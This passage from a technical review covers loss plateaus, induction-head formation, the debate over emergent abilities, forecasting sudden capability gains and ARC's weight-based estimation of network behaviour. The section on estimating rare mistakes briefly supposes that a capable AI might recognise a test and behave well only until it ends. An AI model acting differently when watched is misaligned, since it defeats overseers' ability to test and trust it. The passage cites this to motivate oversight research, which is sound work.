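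The loss plateaued and then fell quickly. During the plateau, the model already gave the first number correctly. Partial solutions also appeared in other tasks, some of which needed two layers.

| Task | Output during the plateau |
|---|---|
| Running sum of a list | First number correct |
| Adding two numbers of up to four digits | Final carry correct |
| Rearranging a list in a given order | Right numbers, wrong order |
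| Counting how often each number occurs | One number repeated |

Copying or reversing a list produced only a very short plateau.

The rest of the output was repetitive. In the main task, the share of output numbers equal to the next one rose to about 80% within the first 50 steps. The model's internal representations of different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction). Neither pattern was present before training. The data alone do not explain the repetition, because the model also output only a few distinct numbers in the running-sum task, where neighbouring answers always differ. When the correct answer was one number repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau. This suggests that repetitive outputs are easy to learn, but Gopalani and Hu leave open why training tends to produce them.

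Attention improved before the loss did. The share of attention on the relevant positions grew gradually from near 0 to nearly 0.8, and it was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely moved. Repetition and similarity declined over the same period.

To test whether attention was the cause, Gopalani and Hu altered it during training. Multiplying the attention on the relevant positions by 10 from the start shortened the plateau and lowered the peak similarity to about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau and the repetition. The plateau disappeared when they froze the attention weights and embeddings (the initial token representations) from a trained model and trained the remaining layers from scratch. It remained when they supplied only the trained embeddings, or only the trained layers that process each position separately. These comparisons are good evidence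 that learning where to attend is the bottleneck in the main task. The plateau also occurred with softmax attention, more heads, up to six layers and a different optimiser.

Similar signs appeared in language models. In four Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity between representations of generated tokens started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many answers consisted of one token repeated. In OLMo-2, which has 7 billion parameters, the similarity was 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, and had fallen to 0.43 by step 600. Large models therefore pass through a similar repetitive state, but these measurements don't establish that slow attention learning causes it, since nobody altered the attention in those models.

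### Why a product of weights starts slowly

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, solved a case in which the delay can be calculated. Each training sequence contains $N$ inputs $x_n$ with answers $y_n=w\cdot x_n$, followed by a new input $x_q$. The rule $w$ changes with every sequence, so the model has to infer it from the examples. With linear attention, and with the key and query merged into one matrix $U_i$ for each head, the prediction is

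$$f=\sum_i v_i\,\beta^{\top}U_i\,x_q,\qquad \beta=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N y_nx_n,$$

where $v_i$ is a value weight. This is a two-layer linear network whose inputs are products of the entries of $\beta$ and $x_q$. As in the two-weight network with the simplest plateau, the gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor, so both grow slowly at first and then faster.

If the inputs have $D$ independent components of variance 1 and the weights start at a very small size $\varepsilon$, the prediction is $\sigma(t)\,\beta\cdot x_q$, with

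$$\sigma(t)=\frac{e^{2\sqrt D\,t}}{\big(1+\frac{1+D}{N}\big)\big(e^{2\sqrt D\,t}-1\big)+\sqrt D/\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $D=4$ and $N=31$, $\sigma$ reaches half its final value at time 2.4 if $\varepsilon=0.01$ and at 3.6 if $\varepsilon=0.001$. In both cases, it takes 1.1 units of time to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value. $\sigma$ again follows the logistic curve, with the same limit on its power series.

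Practical transformers keep the key and query separate, which makes each head's contribution a product of three factors. If each head's key and query have rank one, so that each selects a single direction, the heads learn the directions of the input one at a time. For a direction along which the input has variance $\lambda$, the corresponding weights start to grow as $dv/dt\approx\lambda^2v^2$, so learning it from a starting size $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/(\lambda^2\varepsilon)$. This is the $1/\varepsilon$ scaling that Rawal and DeWeese proved for three small layers. With variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and long contexts, the loss has plateaus at about 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before reaching zero. From the same starting size, the direction with the smallest variance takes 16 times as long to learn as the one with the largest.

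The theory for separate keys and queries assumes that the weights take a particular form during each drop in the loss, and the weights in simulations matched that form well. With the softmax restored, the loss still fell in a single drop when keys and queries were merged and in a series of drops when they were separate. Larger initial weights shortened every plateau, and the largest produced the exponential decay typical of lazy training.

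### Finding one token among many

Attention can be slow to learn even when the initial weights are not small. A head that averages evenly over $T$ tokens gives the one relevant token an attention weight of only $1/T$, so the signal from that token is weak.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, described this with two variables. In their task, the answer is a fixed linear function of one token, which is itself a list of $d$ numbers. Let $w$ measure how much of the function the model has learned, and let $\Delta$ be the relevant token's lead in attention score over the others. Early in training,

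$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{1+\Delta}{\sqrt d\,T},\qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt}=\frac{w}{\sqrt d\,T}.$$

Both variables start at zero. $w$ grows first, because even uniform attention passes on a little of the signal. This lets $\Delta$ grow, and the two then reinforce each other. The plateau lasts roughly $\tfrac12\sqrt d\,T\ln(\sqrt d\,T)$, so doubling the sequence length $T$ slightly more than doubles its duration. Simulations of the simplified model closely followed the predicted scaling. Standard two-layer transformers showed the same kind of delay, but with different powers of $d$ and $T$.

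*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) similarly analyzes a complete induction head. Its simplified two-layer transformer sees $N$ pairs of items and labels and has to recall the label of one item. The paper proves that if all the weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, 19 numbers describe the whole of training, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of these became large, and training those three alone produced almost the same loss curve.

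Muşat and colleagues proved the order in which the three parts of the circuit grow, assuming gradient flow, perpendicular inputs and a question that always concerns the last pair. The output layer grows first, after a time proportional to the number of pairs, $N$. It learns to output the average of everything in the context, which contains a small amount of the correct label. The second attention layer then learns to match the item, although the untrained first layer gives it only a weak signal. The first layer grows last and learns quickly, because the rest of the circuit can already use what it retrieves. The total time grows as $N^2$. In a similar recall task with an ordinary transformer, Zucchet and colleagues measured an exponent of 2.25.

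### When induction heads form in language models

The window that Olsson and colleagues reported lay between 1 and 3 billion tokens of training text, but a later study saw induction heads after as few as 64 million. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the batch size $B$ (texts per update) and the context length $C$ (tokens per text) account for most of the variation. The number of updates before the heads begin to form is approximately

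$$\frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

With $C=1{,}024$, this gives about 2,800 updates for $B=16$ and 780 for $B=512$. The larger batch needs fewer updates but nearly nine times as many tokens. Model size made no significant difference across the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, although Aoyama and colleagues trained only the models with up to 350 million parameters and used existing Pythia checkpoints for the larger ones.

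According to this formula, the heads form earlier with longer contexts, whereas in the recall tasks they form later. Aoyama and colleagues point out that in ordinary text a longer context also supplies more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, which can outweigh the difficulty of finding the right token. But when training time is measured in tokens rather than updates, the onset grows as $C^{0.38}$, so longer contexts delay it in ordinary text too.

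In the recall task, Zucchet and colleagues made the circuit form up to four times sooner by repeating the relevant item within a sequence, and up to twice as soon by using some items more often across sequences. But too much repetition encouraged shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent value, that failed on sequences without repetition.

Aoyama and colleagues found that more repeated pairs in ordinary text made the heads strengthen faster once they had begun to form, but did not significantly affect when they began. Some repetition was still necessary. They generated artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not when it followed only 10% or 20% of the time.

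No special group of texts seems to trigger the change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training samples contributed most to induction heads, and found them spread evenly over training even though the heads' scores jumped. The heads kept developing when the researchers masked 95% of the samples between steps 1,400 and 1,500, during the jump. The paper attributes the jump to steady accumulation that reaches a threshold. The feedback between attention and the other weights could also explain the jump without a separate threshold, because it lets steady training on similar data produce a slow start and a fast finish.

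### How much of the jump comes from the measure

Some of the suddenness depends on which metric researchers plot. Accuracy counts a prediction only when the correct token ranks first, so a model can move that token from last place among 50,257 to second without any gain in accuracy. Aoyama and colleagues accordingly saw accuracy rise slightly later than their other measures. The softmax also sharpens gradual changes. In Zucchet and colleagues' model, the relevant token's share of attention is $1/(1+(T-1)e^{-\Delta})$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\Delta$ is the relevant token's lead in attention score over the others. With 512 tokens, a lead of 3 gives a share of about 4%, a lead of 4 gives 10%, and a lead of 8 gives 85%. A score that rises at a constant rate can therefore produce a sudden shift of attention.

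Some abruptness remains even with a better measure. Aoyama and colleagues also saw abrupt changes in the attention pattern and in the average rank of the correct token. In the solved model of linear attention, the weights grow mostly during a small part of the training time. Gopalani and Hu's attention measure rose more gradually than the loss fell, so the abruptness of the internal change depends on the task as well as on the variable measured.

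### Delay and competition

The established mechanism delays the formation of the circuit. The solvable models contain a product of parts that each depend on the others, and intervening on the attention changes the length of the plateau. The timing is also evidence against random escape over a barrier, which would make the waiting time vary widely between runs. Aoyama and colleagues ran six training configurations with three random starts each and found little variation in when the heads formed.

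Competition between solutions can affect how long the delay lasts. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trained transformers on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, with new probabilities for every sequence. The models first gave every token equal probability, then used the frequencies of single tokens in the sequence, and finally switched rapidly to the frequencies of pairs. The researchers found evidence that the simpler solutions delayed the final one. But an early solution can also help, as in Muşat and colleagues' model, where learning to output an average gives the second attention layer something to improve. The shortcuts that appear with heavy repetition are a clearer case of competition, because they can leave the model with the wrong solution for a long time.

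This kind of delay does not look like a small finite-width effect, because the reduction to 19 numbers holds at any model size and the measured onset in language models hardly depends on size. The more relevant small quantity in the recall model is $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of pairs in the context. As with other plateaus, the leading term should include the induction head's formation only if time is measured in units that grow with the delay, here as $N^2$.

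## Sudden gains in the abilities of large language models

An induction head forms at a particular moment in one training run, but many of the best-known jumps in language models appear when researchers compare finished models of different sizes. In plots of these jumps, each point is a separate model, and the horizontal axis is the number of parameters or the amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

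Larger language models usually differ from smaller ones not only in width and depth but also in the amount of text they are trained on. If an ability appears abruptly late in training, the smaller model may have stopped training before that point and the larger one after it. A jump in ability between the two models therefore doesn't show that the ability becomes possible only at a certain size.

### The claim and the reply

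Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOPs (13 billion parameters), then improved sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with $3\times10^{23}$ to $5\times10^{23}$ FLOPs did much better. But on six of the tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the models' loss on the correct answers was already falling at sizes where their scores were still near chance.

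In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden gains come mainly from how researchers score answers. Many tests count an answer as right only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets a 20-token answer entirely right with probability $q^{20}$.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
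|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then climbs quickly. Small tests exaggerate the effect because a model that is right 0.1% of the time has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, which require either an exact match with the correct text or the right option in a multiple-choice question.

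This explains why early progress can be invisible, but it doesn't show that every jump is an illusion. An answer of $m$ tokens is entirely right with probability $e^{-m\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss per token. Raising that probability from 10% to 90% requires $\ell$ to fall by a factor of about 22, however long the answer is. So the probability rises steeply only if the loss on that task falls fast as models grow.

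### Jumps under smoother scores

Some jumps remain when researchers replace accuracy with a continuous score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluated training checkpoints on MMLU and a similar benchmark, C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). All three began to improve only once the pretraining loss, a model's average loss on general text, fell below a threshold. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found jumps in the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

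*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, French–English translation and phonetic transliteration to the list. It also criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the total range of performance by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes. Four models with accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a score of 85/10, or 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent even though accuracy rises by 70 percentage points at the last step.

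Similar evidence comes from a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several continuous measures of a small model's vocabulary and output changed abruptly at the same time, which is hard to explain by one badly chosen score.

Even a real jump in a test score may reflect a narrower ability than the test's name suggests. MMLU requires a model to know the answer and to give it as one of the listed options. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes the jump on MMLU mainly to learning this format. A sudden rise in the score therefore doesn't show that the model suddenly learned the 57 subjects the test covers.

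### Identical training, different outcomes

Most studies of scale train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers, with models of the same size differing only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, written in reverse, and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size, varying width and depth separately.

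At many sizes, the results fell into two groups. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and others failed almost completely. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

Suppose a successful training run scores 90% and a failed one scores 5%. If the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the average score rises smoothly from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%, but the median score jumps from 5% to 90% between the second size and the third. Someone who trains only one model at each size will usually see a jump or a zigzag, and where it appears will depend on chance.

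One change was abrupt even across the whole population of models. No model with fewer than three layers, or with only one attention head per layer, could add longer numbers. Just above those sizes, a separate group of successful models appeared. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a study with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum size.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously, and still found two groups, so harsh scoring did not create them. In a separate counting task with 250 seeds per size, average accuracy fell over a range of widths and then recovered. The successful runs kept improving throughout, so the average fell because fewer runs succeeded.

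Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They trained the smaller model with 80 seeds for each mixture.

| Share of MMLU questions in training | Results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model |
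|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% accuracy |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All runs around 25% or above |

When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, all the larger models scored about 25% or more. The loss on the correct answers also split into groups, while the loss on general training text did not. But guessing among four options gives 25%, and a score near zero means that the model did not produce a valid option, so the split is mostly about the answer format. Retraining the top of a finished model is also much less random than training from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show how much the abilities of large models vary between complete training runs.

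A theory that averages over random starts could therefore predict the smooth average correctly but describe almost no individual network, because few are near that average. The odds here depend on which solution training happens to reach, whereas those in the two-state example depend on equilibrium.

### How many sharp gains make a smooth loss

The pretraining loss of language models falls smoothly, roughly as a power of size, data or computation, even as particular abilities jump. Both can happen if the loss adds up a great many skills that models learn at different times. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) worked this out for multitask sparse parity, a task that Michaud and colleagues had introduced.

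Each input contains a label that selects one of many skills, followed by 32 random bits. Each skill depends on its own three bits, and the correct answer is whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Some skills come up much more often than others. Skill $k$ has frequency

$$p_k\propto k^{-(1+\alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant.

Nam and colleagues' simplified model already contains the right function for each skill and only has to learn its strength, which is a product of two weights. As in the simplest plateau, this gives a logistic curve. If $u_k$ is the fraction of skill $k$ learned by time $t$, and $u_0$ is its small starting value,

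$$u_k(t)=\frac{1}{1+(1/u_0-1)\,e^{-c\,p_k t}},$$

where $c$ depends on the learning rate and the size of the target. The time to learn half of a skill is proportional to $1/p_k$, and therefore to $k^{1+\alpha}$. For $\alpha=0.6$, the second skill takes 3 times as long as the first, the tenth 40 times and the hundredth about 1,600 times.

The total loss is proportional to $\sum_k p_k(1-u_k)^2$. By time $t$, the model has learned roughly the first $k_*$ skills, where $k_*\propto t^{1/(1+\alpha)}$. The rest have a combined frequency proportional to $k_*^{-\alpha}$, so

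$$\mathcal L\propto t^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and a very large number of skills, training ten times longer divides the loss by about 2.4. The separate steps soon overlap too much to tell apart. If $u_0=0.001$, each skill takes about 64% as long to rise from 10% to 90% as it does to reach its midpoint, but the eleventh skill reaches its midpoint only 16% later than the tenth.

A smooth power law is therefore weak evidence of whether individual skills are learned suddenly or gradually. If the error on each skill decayed gradually, as an exponential with a rate proportional to $p_k$, the total loss would follow the same power of $t$. A rare skill also barely affects the total. At $\alpha=0.6$, the hundredth skill accounts for about 0.03% of the starting loss, so a prediction of the loss accurate to 0.1% could miss it.

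Nam and colleagues compared the simplified model with a two-layer network of width 1,000 trained on five skills. The network had to discover each skill's function, so it learned about 22 times more slowly than the model. They measured this factor on a network with a single skill, and it then predicted when each of the five skills would begin to appear in the larger task. The network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill because its neurons improved at different speeds. In a transformer, the times at which skills appeared also grew as $k^{1+\alpha}$.

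The result assumes that skills do not interact, but real abilities often build on each other. Nobody can list the skills in ordinary text or count how often each is needed. The model shows that sharp gains can occur alongside a smooth loss, but not that language models learn this way.

### Forecasting the jumps

Pretraining loss is useful for forecasts because it combines both horizontal axes. Snell and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss scored about the same as each other on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Loss alone is not always enough to forecast performance, however. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or jumped.

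A harder problem is to predict a jump when every available model is still at chance. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned such models on the task in question, meaning that they trained them briefly on examples of it. Fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher pretraining loss than models that saw only a few examples in their prompt, and more fine-tuning data moved this point further. The researchers fitted the shift with

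$$E(D)=k(\ln D)^a+C,$$

where $E$ is the pretraining loss at which performance starts to rise, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and $k$, $a$ and $C$ are fitted constants. Extrapolating $D$ down to the few examples in a prompt then predicts where the ordinary model will begin to improve.

Researchers used checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the loss at which sudden gains would begin in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on four benchmarks. All four predictions were accurate to within 0.1 nats, the unit of loss based on natural logarithms. On MMLU and GSM8K, the method needed about a quarter of the training computation required to reach that point. On the other two benchmarks, it needed about half.

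An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. For APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, Snell and colleagues predicted that the LLaMA 2 family would start to improve about 0.15 nats below the loss of its 70-billion-parameter model. Reaching that loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because no such model existed.

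Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models expert-written solutions and measured how well the models predicted each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the tokens of a correct solution well, so these measures can improve before the model's own answers do. The researchers used measures from the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast its accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for those from computation.

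The advantage varied a lot between benchmarks. On HellaSwag the error was 0.3 points, compared with 9.4 for the forecast from loss. On OpenBookQA it was 6.9 points, while the forecast from computation was almost exact. All the forecasts came from one model's training run, and the benchmarks were not chosen for sudden jumps, so the result is better evidence about steady improvement than about abilities that appear abruptly.

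Internal measurements can give earlier warning when researchers know the mechanism. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. Their ability to continue repeated sequences appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Induction heads need another attention head that records the previous token, and this head passed a chosen threshold a median of 975 steps earlier. A threshold on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

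Howe used half of the runs to set a prediction interval 300 steps wide, which contained the correct time for all 15 other runs. The same rule, fixed in advance, also worked for all 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay between warning and ability. A proportional rule did better, since across 80 runs the warning typically came after 84% of the total wait. This agrees with the solvable models of plateaus, where the useful unit of time grows with the delay.

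The warning also gave false alarms for all ten models in one test. Howe designed a language in which recording the previous token was useful in itself, and trained the models on a version without the repetition needed for the ability to form. Also requiring an early improvement in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms. Such a forecast therefore depends on knowing the ability and its mechanism beforehand, and so far it has given precise results only for very small models.

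### Obstacles to an expansion for large models

Nobody seems to have carried out an expansion in width, depth or learning rate for a trained language model of practical size. The claim that such an expansion would miss the model's sudden gains at every finite order is therefore extrapolated from small models.

Much of the difficulty comes from the data. Computing even the frozen kernel requires comparing every pair of training examples, which is $10^{24}$ pairs for a trillion tokens, before any corrections. Solvable theories avoid this by assuming inputs with a simple mathematical description, such as Gaussian noise or separate skills. Simon and colleagues point out that nobody has found such a description for real data, and that the dynamics also depend in subtle ways on the training settings. Large models also have far more training examples than neurons per layer, the case Ringel and colleagues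 warned about.

Jumps in ability across model sizes pose a further problem for an expansion in $1/n$, which starts from infinitely wide networks and adds corrections for finite width. If an ability appears as width increases, and the infinite-width limit allows feature learning, the leading term may already include the ability. The corrections then have to account for its absence in narrower networks.

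Nam and colleagues' theory gives an example that an expansion in $1/n$ misses, where $n$ is the network's width. With unlimited data and training time, their network needs about four neurons per skill and tends to learn the most frequent skills first. If there are $K$ skills, the simplified theory predicts zero loss for every width above $4K$. Every coefficient of the series around infinite width is then zero, so the series does not show that narrower networks lack some skills. With infinitely many skills, the loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. For $\alpha=0.6$, this is not a whole power of $1/n$, so an ordinary series cannot represent it.

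As with plateaus, a moving window fixes this. If we hold $n/k$ fixed as $n$ and $k$ grow, the leading term shows skill $k$ appearing when this ratio passes 4.

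## Estimating the behaviour of a trained network from its weights

The expansions described so far are meant to predict what training will produce. Once a network is trained, that prediction is unnecessary because the weights are available. An estimate of the network's average behaviour from those weights, with a known error, would be useful even if the expansions missed the abrupt changes during training.

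### Competing with sampling

Estimating a network's average output from $N$ random inputs gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of a single output divided by $N$. For rare behaviour, this error shrinks too slowly to be useful. If a network makes a dangerous mistake on one input in a million, estimating that rate to within 10% takes about 100 million runs. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until the test ends.

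The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, wants to estimate such averages from the weights instead of by sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a mistake that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Observing the mistake by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them. This shortcut relies on the conditions being independent. If they had a common cause and always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of $10^{12}$.

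ARC conjectures that, for any type of network, some "mechanistic" estimator is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation, provided the estimator is given an explanation of whatever structure the network has. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network takes 20 binary inputs and outputs 1 in all of the hundred cases checked. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1. If there is no reason to expect anything but 0 elsewhere, a mechanistic estimate counts only the hundred known cases and gives 100 out of 1,048,576, or about 0.0001. A mechanistic estimate of 1 would require an explanation of why the network outputs 1 everywhere. The rule guards against networks that behave well only during testing.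 But until someone defines "mechanistic" precisely, nobody can prove or refute the principle in general.

The evidence so far comes from random problems, which have no special structure to explain. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that roughly match sampling on tasks such as counting the solutions of a random logical formula. ARC's method still does worse than sampling on one of the tasks, computing the permanent of a random matrix.

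### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

ARC's main method for networks is cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022. It summarises each layer's activity by its cumulants and calculates how the next layer changes them. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant involves three neurons and, if their means are zero, equals the average of their product. For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants above second order are zero, so the method is an expansion around a Gaussian.

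The calculation starts from inputs with a known distribution, here independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. It then repeats two steps. The first is multiplying by a layer's weights, which changes the cumulants simply and exactly. The new means are weighted sums of the old ones, each new covariance is a doubly weighted sum of old covariances, and higher cumulants follow the same pattern.

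The nonlinear function is harder. If a neuron's incoming sum is Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, its average activity after a ReLU is

$$m\,\Phi(m/s)+s\,\phi(m/s),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a given point. The covariance of two neurons after a nonlinear function $\sigma$ is an infinite series,

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\sigma(z_i),\sigma(z_j)]=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{a_k^{(i)}a_k^{(j)}}{k!}\,\mathrm{Cov}[z_i,z_j]^k,$$

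with coefficients $a_k$ that come from writing $\sigma$ in Hermite polynomials. When the incoming sums are not quite Gaussian, further terms contain the higher cumulants. The method keeps cumulants up to some order $K$ and drops the rest.

In a random ReLU network of width 256 whose weights have variance $2/n$, each neuron's incoming sum in the first hidden layer has mean 0 and variance about 2. The sums of two different neurons have a typical covariance of 0.125. The first two terms of the series are 0.031 and 0.0006, so truncating the series early causes little error, and even less in a wider network.

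For the variance of a single neuron, however, extra width does not make the same series more accurate. Its first two terms are 0.50 and 0.16, out of an exact total of 0.68. Wu and colleagues therefore separately treat any cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once. When they left out this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped shrinking with width.

In the second layer, the incoming sums no longer have mean zero. A typical mean is $+0.8$ or $-0.8$, with a variance of about 1.36. The neuron's average activity is 0.97 if the mean is $+0.8$ and 0.17 if it is $-0.8$. Cumulant propagation can distinguish these two neurons because it uses the actual weights.

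### Results for random networks

For random networks of width $n$ and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$. Sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, so the algorithm is faster by a factor of $n$. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a target error $\varepsilon^2$ of order $1/n^2$ or smaller.

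This error is an average over random networks. At most 1% of networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average, but the calculation does not identify which ones. The theorem therefore bounds the error across the population of random networks but does not guarantee a small error for any particular network.

Experiments at width 256 agree with the theory for shallow networks. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four, the advantage was usually between 10 and 100 times, and sometimes more than 100. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Higher orders could also increase the error in narrow networks, much as adding terms to a divergent series eventually makes the approximation worse. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because ARC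 has not seriously tried to optimise the code.

The advantage over sampling is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a threshold, so that the output was 1 only when the incoming value exceeded 3. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. Its error was below 30% even for probabilities of about two in a million, where sampling does worse than guessing zero.

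Since the estimates are smooth functions of the weights, one can also train on them. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 this way to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the smaller network stops being random as soon as it starts to learn.

Depth is the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of one output, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$. The same ratio $L/n$ controls the width expansion, but here it applies to an average over inputs. If depth $L$ grows in proportion to width $n$, the ratio stays fixed and extra width no longer reduces the error. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* lists this case as an open problem, even for random weights.

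### The 2026 estimation challenge

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited entrants to estimate the average activity of every neuron in the last layer of random ReLU networks, using no more than a fixed amount of computation. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

The first phase of the White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks of width 256 and raised the depth from 8 layers in the warm-up to 32 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, which closed on 17 October, to give cumulant methods a better chance.

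Wu and colleagues' conjecture may explain why depth made such a difference. The table shows how many sample runs would give the same error as a third-order calculation, assuming the unknown constant is 1.

| Network | $L/n$ | Equivalent number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Width 256, 4 hidden layers | 0.016 | 260,000 |
| Width 256, 8 hidden layers | 0.031 | 33,000 |
| Width 256, 32 hidden layers (Phase 1) | 0.125 | 500 |
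| Width 1,024, 16 hidden layers (Phase 2) | 0.016 | 260,000 |

The budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs in both phases. The true constant may be far from 1, so only the comparison between rows is very informative. That comparison puts the second phase at the same level as the four-layer networks on which ARC's method had already won.

Two entrants investigated why the method fails at depth 32. Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, tested the second-order version on 40 networks and found an error 39 times that of Henry's sampling entry. The error built up across layers. One step of the calculation was more accurate than the sampling entry when it used the true means and covariances of the previous layer, but the final error was 52 times larger when each layer's estimate fed into the next.

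Henry then replaced parts of the estimate with true values at every layer. Correcting the means removed nearly all the extra error. Correcting only the covariances made the result worse, because their errors had partly cancelled the errors in the means. For the same reason, corrections that were almost exact for one layer made the whole chain less accurate. Fitting the corrections to the errors the chain actually makes, using 4,096 sample runs per network, reduced the final error about eightfold.

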